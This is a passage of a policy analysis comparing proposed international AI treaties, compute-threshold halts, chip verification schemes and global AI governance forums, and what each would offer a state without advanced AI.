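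O'Keefe acknowledges other gaps. The framework works best if private companies do most of the AI development, because a government may be less willing to regulate its own projects. Earlier arms control bodies were short of money, and this one could be too. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the framework would be much weaker without China as a member.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter exchange of regulation for access to chips. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify national regulation. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified systems could import advanced chips. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the frontier training runs.

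Under this plan, the example state would need a certified regulator before it could import even one replacement chip, though it has no frontier developer to regulate. Every importer would face the same condition, but an import ban would do little harm to a country that makes its own chips, so the penalty would hurt the states furthest from the frontier most. If the agency copied the IAEA's Board, the example state could compete for an elected seat.

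The phrase "an IAEA for AI" also leaves unclear which states would be inspected. An agency that copied the IAEA's unequal inspections might inspect the example state but not the United States or China, while a different one might inspect all three.

### A single owner

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea that one international organisation should own the dangerous technology. In their "International Monopoly", a single body would control the most advanced AI. By pooling members' resources, it might get so far ahead that nobody would try to compete. They think this would need less intrusive monitoring than limiting many separate national projects, although governments might lose some sovereignty.

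No state would be allowed to build frontier AI on its own, so the example state would be in the same legal position as the United States. Everything else would depend on the organisation's charter, including whether poor members had votes and who could use the models. A single country could also reach such a lead without a charter, and the example state would then get whatever that country chose to offer.

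Hendrycks and colleagues reject the national version, arguing that satellites could easily observe an American project to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) and that China would not wait passively for the result. They add that an international consortium has attracted less interest from policymakers. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible.

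### A halt that binds the leaders too

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such a halt in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears humanity would go extinct if anyone built superintelligence with present methods.

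The draft agreement would forbid every party, including the United States and China, to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Frontier models already exceeded the upper limit in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

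Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building under continuous monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research into better general training methods and better AI chips, but not specialised work such as medical diagnosis.

All parties would face the same training limits, but an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would control them. The Council would approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of the technical body, and each member would have a veto. It could add members, and it could amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties. Those parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and makes most decisions by simple majority.

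Under the draft, any party could request a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it. The United States and China would have other ways to monitor each other, since both would have inspectors at every training run that needs approval and would receive everything the technical body learned. The other parties would have to trust that the two were monitoring each other closely.

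Leaving the agreement would be hard. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Any party could then take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that the state was working towards superintelligence. These include military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort.

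The example state's 1,000 chips would all be monitored, but the state could still own them and run existing models on them. It could train models using up to 10²² operations without approval, which would take its cluster less than three hours. Training that used more than that, up to 10²⁴ operations, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The state would owe nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members would fund.

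The draft agreement would give a state without advanced AI no access to models it did not train unless their owners agreed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit, and their owners could go on using and selling them. The halt would stop the gap from growing through larger training runs, but it would also preserve much of the gap that existed when it took effect.

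Set side by side, the designs give the example state these rights:

| Design | Train | Buy | Inspect | Vote on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Models below a limit not yet set | Hosted access, and chips up to that limit | Nobody | Nothing inside the club |
| Denial to rogue actors | No fixed limit | Chips, if exporters trust it | Nobody | Nothing |
| Chips for Peace | Models without dangerous capabilities freely, others under common standards | Chips, while it complies | Other members, through mutual evaluation | Standards, by a rule not yet set |
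| IAEA for AI with a chip agreement | Whatever its certified regulator allows | Chips, once certified | Nobody directly | Depends on the agency's board |
| International monopoly | Nothing at the frontier | Depends on the charter | Nobody directly | Depends on the charter |
| Halt for all | Up to 10²² operations freely, up to 10²⁴ with approval | Chips from members, chip-making machines if both powers agree | Can request an inspection that either power can veto | Nothing binding |

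### What a supplier can give and take back

O'Keefe lists several forms that benefit sharing could take: subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. Chips and model weights could also be shared, but O'Keefe warns that a state might break the agreement and keep them. The forms differ in how much dangerous capability they pass on and how easily the supplier can stop providing them. The table lists them from least to most dangerous.

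| Form | Dangerous capability passed on | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None directly | Supplier can stop payments but not recover them |
| Hosted access to a model | Little, if the safeguards hold | Immediate, though the customer keeps the answers |
| Computing time in the supplier's data centre | Some, since the customer may run or train its own models | Immediate |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Much, since the owner can train and run models unseen | Difficult, though chips age within a few years |
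| Weights of a frontier model | The whole model, with safeguards the holder can remove | Impossible |

The exact order is debatable, since a thousand chips without a good model may be less dangerous than unfiltered access to a very good one. But the forms that are safest for the supplier are mostly the least dependable for the recipient. A non-possessor that accepts permanent limits in return for hosted access would be relying on a benefit that can end overnight, as hosted access did in June 2026.

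An agreement could narrow this difference by changing who is allowed to stop the supply. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would keep working only while several governments renewed their licence, as a way to disable the chips of a country that leaves. A similar mechanism could protect recipients if the rules required several governments to agree before a member's chips were disabled. No single supplier could then cut off a member during an unrelated quarrel. However, the engineering is not ready, and suppliers would have to give up their power to cut off members unilaterally.

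Money passes on no dangerous capability, but nobody knows what sum would be fair in exchange for limits on a technology with uses in almost every industry. O'Keefe admits that researchers are far from knowing what a just scheme would look like. Theory gives some reason to think that firm promises matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager in which formal guarantees to share the gains persuade some weaker states to drop out of a technology race.

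### Checking possessors as well as non-possessors

Inspectors can count chips, measure the electricity a data centre draws and watch its network traffic. The owner can declare what the chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun part of the work to check that the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off if inspectors still could not tell what they were being used for.

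These methods work on American data centres as well as on anyone else's, and larger sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 100,000 H100s to be hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, the size of the example state's cluster, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The leading developers have the most visible data centres, so technical difficulty is a poor reason for exempting them.

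Secrecy is a stronger reason. A government can let inspectors count its warheads without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon depends on the target not knowing about it. As Emery-Xu and colleagues put it, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they comply. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, and concede that other parties might find this unfair. Countries with large military data centres would gain most from this exception.

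Monitoring built into the chips could reduce the need for inspectors to visit. Scher and colleagues estimate that a version able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors on site.

Checking what finished models do is harder than checking whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement predates Mythos 5 and other 2026 models and may no longer hold. If a finished model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor its everyday use, which would be far more intrusive for everyone.

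### Cheaper training wears down a fixed limit

A limit on computing power is meant to limit what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But as training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year.

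The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations when an agreement begins. The last column shows how low the size limit for unmonitored groups of chips would have to be to give the same protection as a limit of 16 H100s at the start.

| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100s | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 12 days | 16 chips |
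| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4 days | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 31 hours | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 hours | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.5 hours | A fifth of a chip |

A little after the fourth year, the model would need fewer than 10²² operations, so anyone could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

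This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they call unfortunate but necessary. Their draft would also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay were dangerous, after which the Council would have to agree. They hope the research ban can be narrow, and they think governments could keep track of many of the top researchers, since the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff. Under the ban, the example state's computer scientists could build tools for hospitals and farms but could not publish a better way to train general models.

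The same arithmetic creates a problem for the unequal designs. If the possessors continue their research and the results leak or appear in journals, training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips for everyone. To hold other states at a fixed level of ability, the possessors would have to cut those states' chip allowance every year because of progress made in their own laboratories. Non-possessors would then fall further behind without having done anything. Alternatively, the possessors could leave the allowance unchanged and let other states eventually become able to train models at the dangerous level. The possessors' own models would probably be further ahead by then, which may be enough for a government that mainly wants a lead, but not for one that fears a small group could use a model of that level to make a biological weapon.

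### Would the great powers sign?

The main objection to equal limits is that the countries that matter most would refuse them. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Biological weapons were easy to give up because nuclear weapons were more effective. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mostly banned things the superpowers had already lost interest in. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once missile defences began to look viable.

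Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would treat as danger signs. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of developing advanced AI in secret and would keep developing its own.

Scher and colleagues agree that neither Washington nor Beijing would have signed their draft in 2025, but argue that leaders who took even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction seriously would change their minds. The draft centres on verification, and its vetoes are meant to protect the two powers' interests. They also describe a gradual route in which the two governments would begin with a joint declaration and secure communication channels, then give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

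The historical record is less decisive than it looks, because it concerns weapons that their owners wanted. A government that believed superintelligence would destroy every country, including its own, would have no use for it, and no earlier treaty was made in quite that situation. But the case then depends on both governments coming to believe this. Hatz reports a similar conclusion from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

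Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state unsure whether it will win a race prefers rules that limit the race and protect the losers, but shifts toward rules that keep others out as it grows more confident of winning. If they are right, equal terms are easiest to negotiate while the outcome is uncertain.

### Would the others stay?

Unequal terms, by contrast, would impose an economic cost on countries outside the club, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect those countries to protest unless the club compensates them. They propose guaranteeing these countries access to the economic benefits, but accept that if only some nations hold transformative AI there is "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". O'Keefe responds by proposing more generous benefits that the recipients help to design. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by aiming their controls at far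 fewer countries.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would need nearly every state to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. They expect other states to join because those states would come to understand the danger, because only members could have large chip clusters, and because the United States and China could impose sanctions on states that refused.

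How much resentment would matter depends largely on whether China helps run the scheme. If only the United States and its allies run it, a dissatisfied state can turn to Chinese chips and open models, so the terms have to be attractive enough to keep it in. If the United States and China run it together, dissatisfied states have almost no alternative, and the two could impose terms that most countries disliked, as the superpowers to some extent did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

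Even then, they would need other countries' help. In the nuclear regime, the clearest effect of perceived unfairness was that states resisted new rules, and AI limits would need new rules constantly. The draft halt avoids this problem by letting two governments change the rules alone, but finding chips without other countries' cooperation would be harder. Satellites may find the largest data centres, but the plan relies on each country's own police, tax records and customs officers to find the smaller ones. A government that resented the agreement could stay in it and file its declarations on time while making little effort to search.

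## International AI forums and who has a seat in them

Most treaty designs that researchers have drafted would give states without advanced AI little say. Those states do have seats in some existing forums, including two that the UN General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025. Neither can issue binding orders. One is a scientific panel that assesses AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

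### The UN scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once. The founding resolution calls for regional and gender balance and allows at most two members of any one nationality. This limit is the same for the United States and China as for small countries, whereas the IAEA's Board has seats for the most technically advanced states.

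The panel's main job is to summarise existing research in an annual report. It covers only civilian AI and may not prescribe policy. It cannot inspect a laboratory or make a company hand over data.

Even so, the United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

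The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and institutions, as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. Britain asked panel members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

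The panel cannot regulate anything, so the American government was probably worried about what the panel's reports might lead to. Six months earlier, the government had let the panel's founding resolution pass without a vote.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented a preliminary report it had completed in three months (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary that records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills but does not oblige anyone to pay for them. The next session is due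 in New York in May 2027.

Governments disagreed about what the Dialogue was for. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, compared their written statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77, Turkey and Japan did not mention human rights. Uruguay appears on both sides because it delivered the Group's statement as well as its own. A bloc of very different governments tends to ask for what no member will oppose, so its statements don't fully reflect what each member wants.

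The scholars also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security. They thought universal access to the technology was the theme most likely to lead to real commitments.

### What developing states have asked for

The Group's requests were mostly about access too. In G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay told the Dialogue that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" and that developing countries needed more than connections to the internet. They also lacked computing capacity, data, energy, research centres and trained people. The Group made several specific requests:

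- **Training.** Support for universities, regulators and public administrations should be permanent, not a series of isolated courses.
- **Technology and data.** The Group wanted technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure.
- **Money.** It asked governments to put into practice the voluntary funding options that Guterres had set out in a report.
- **A say.** It called the UN the most legitimate forum and argued that AI governance can't succeed if only the most capable countries shape it.

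The Group also asked for "policy space", meaning freedom for each government to set its own rules. It accepted that human oversight and safeguards against bias are essential, provided countries get help to put them into practice. At preparatory talks in April, the G77 had asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend at all.

The South Centre, a policy organisation set up by developing countries, referred explicitly to benefit sharing in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned of developing countries' growing dependence on foreign AI systems, including some trained on those countries' own data.

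The Group did not demand limits on the leading AI powers, and the co-chairs listed no such demand among the common themes of the discussion. The Group did not ask the United States or China to stop training larger models, admit inspectors or accept a deadline. In the 1960s, by contrast, non-nuclear states pressed hard for disarmament. One reason for the difference is probably that another country's bomb is only a threat, while its advanced model may also be something to buy or download. Another is that China is a leading AI power and the Group speaks on its behalf too. Governments that hope to build their own models one day may also not want to set a precedent for limiting them.

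Some developing states have gone further on their own. At the G20 summit of large economies in Johannesburg in November 2025, Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called for a global compact on AI. According to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, he wanted human oversight, safety by design, and strict restrictions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. These limits on how people use AI would apply in India as much as in the United States, and would not slow the companies that build the most capable models. Deccan Herald noted that even this proposal conflicted with American policy, which rejects centralised international control of AI.

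### Summits with a guest list

Britain started a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the guests. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the most serious risks (PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*). Quartz reported that the meeting also produced plans for an expert panel and a deal to test companies' models before release. Fewer governments joined the testing deal, which was a more practical commitment than the declaration, and China was not among them.

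Later hosts invited more countries and changed the agenda. South Korea held the second summit in 2024, France the third in 2025 and India the fourth in 2026, the first in a developing country. India also co-chaired the Paris meeting, where China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain did not. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation. A government's say in these summits depends on the host, which changes every time.

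### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A Chinese official said at the time that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). No country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

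Xi Jinping presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and its functions match several of the Group of 77's requests. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is about 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. This is a real offer, but it is small compared with the need the Group describes, and China can choose to stop it.

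The organisation sits outside the UN, but Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The value of membership will depend on how members vote and who funds the organisation. None of the functions announced so far would limit what China builds.

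### Britain's Manchester Compact

The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. Most developing countries have no seat of their own, and the country that holds the presidency each year has a good deal of control over the meetings. President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit and then announced that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

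G20 officials met in North Carolina in September 2026, under the American presidency, to discuss AI. The White House wanted members not to create any new body to govern AI, while Canada wanted more emphasis on public trust and safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person. The meeting produced the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, industry and economic growth.

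Britain takes over the presidency for 2027 and wants a different approach. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

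Burnham had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Altman. The announcement does not mention any foreign government helping to choose the four aims. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, and the G20 would then discuss them. Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If that happens, most developing countries would first see the standards after others had drafted them, much as most governments did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

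There is a case for starting this way. The Institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A few companies build those systems, so their governments' agreement matters most. The first three aims would also, unusually, put duties mainly on the leaders. The fourth is more likely to cause trouble for others, because someone has to decide who counts as a bad actor. Britain has offered other countries the Institute's help in testing models, but not computing power or money.

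The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Trump rejects global AI rules.

| Forum | Who shaped it | Who can join | Power to limit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members, by consensus | Every state can attend the Dialogue | None |
| AI summits | The host and its guests | Whoever the next host invites | Voluntary promises only |
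| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, then 29 founding signatories | Any willing government | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, after talks with company heads | G20 members first | Proposed outside checks on developers |

### Does an open forum have to be a weak one?

The forums open to every government have so far not restricted anyone's AI. The United States decided alone on the measures that did, the Diffusion Rule and the order of June 2026. In November 2026 it also agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Governments seem unable to combine wide participation with real limits.

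The link between a forum's size and its ability to agree on limits is weaker than it looks. A small membership isn't enough, since the G20 agreed on no limits under American leadership. Open forums have restricted nobody partly because most of their members haven't asked them to. If developing states demanded limits on the leading AI states and those states refused, that would be better evidence that open forums can't impose them.

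The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception. Twenty-seven countries adopted it, most of them without a frontier developer, and it binds American and Chinese companies that sell there. States without the most advanced AI were able to put legal limits on companies that have it because those companies want access to a large, rich market. If Togo passed the same law, a company could simply stop selling there. Governments outside the Union also had no vote on the Act.

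The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), comes closer to combining the two. It is a binding treaty, and the United States, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and several other non-members of the Council helped to negotiate it. But no African state did, and a country that was not in the talks can join only if every party agrees. The convention also exempts national defence and most research, and lets governments exclude national security activities. It restricts how parties may use AI on people but does not limit how capable their models may become.

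Outside AI, the clearest exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the states with the largest stockpiles had come to see the weapons as dispensable. The International Seabed Authority is another. Governments created it to regulate mining of the deep ocean floor before such mining was practical. But according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the Authority failed to bring in the United States, which had wanted weighted votes.

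An open body can restrict its members only if the states that hold the technology join and accept the limits. The United States can already act alone, so it has little reason to give a forum power over its own companies. Forethought describes compromises from other fields. In ITER, an international project to develop fusion energy, the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and each other member has about 10 per cent, but many decisions must be unanimous. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it gave up some control to create an international one, Intelsat, because it wanted goodwill.
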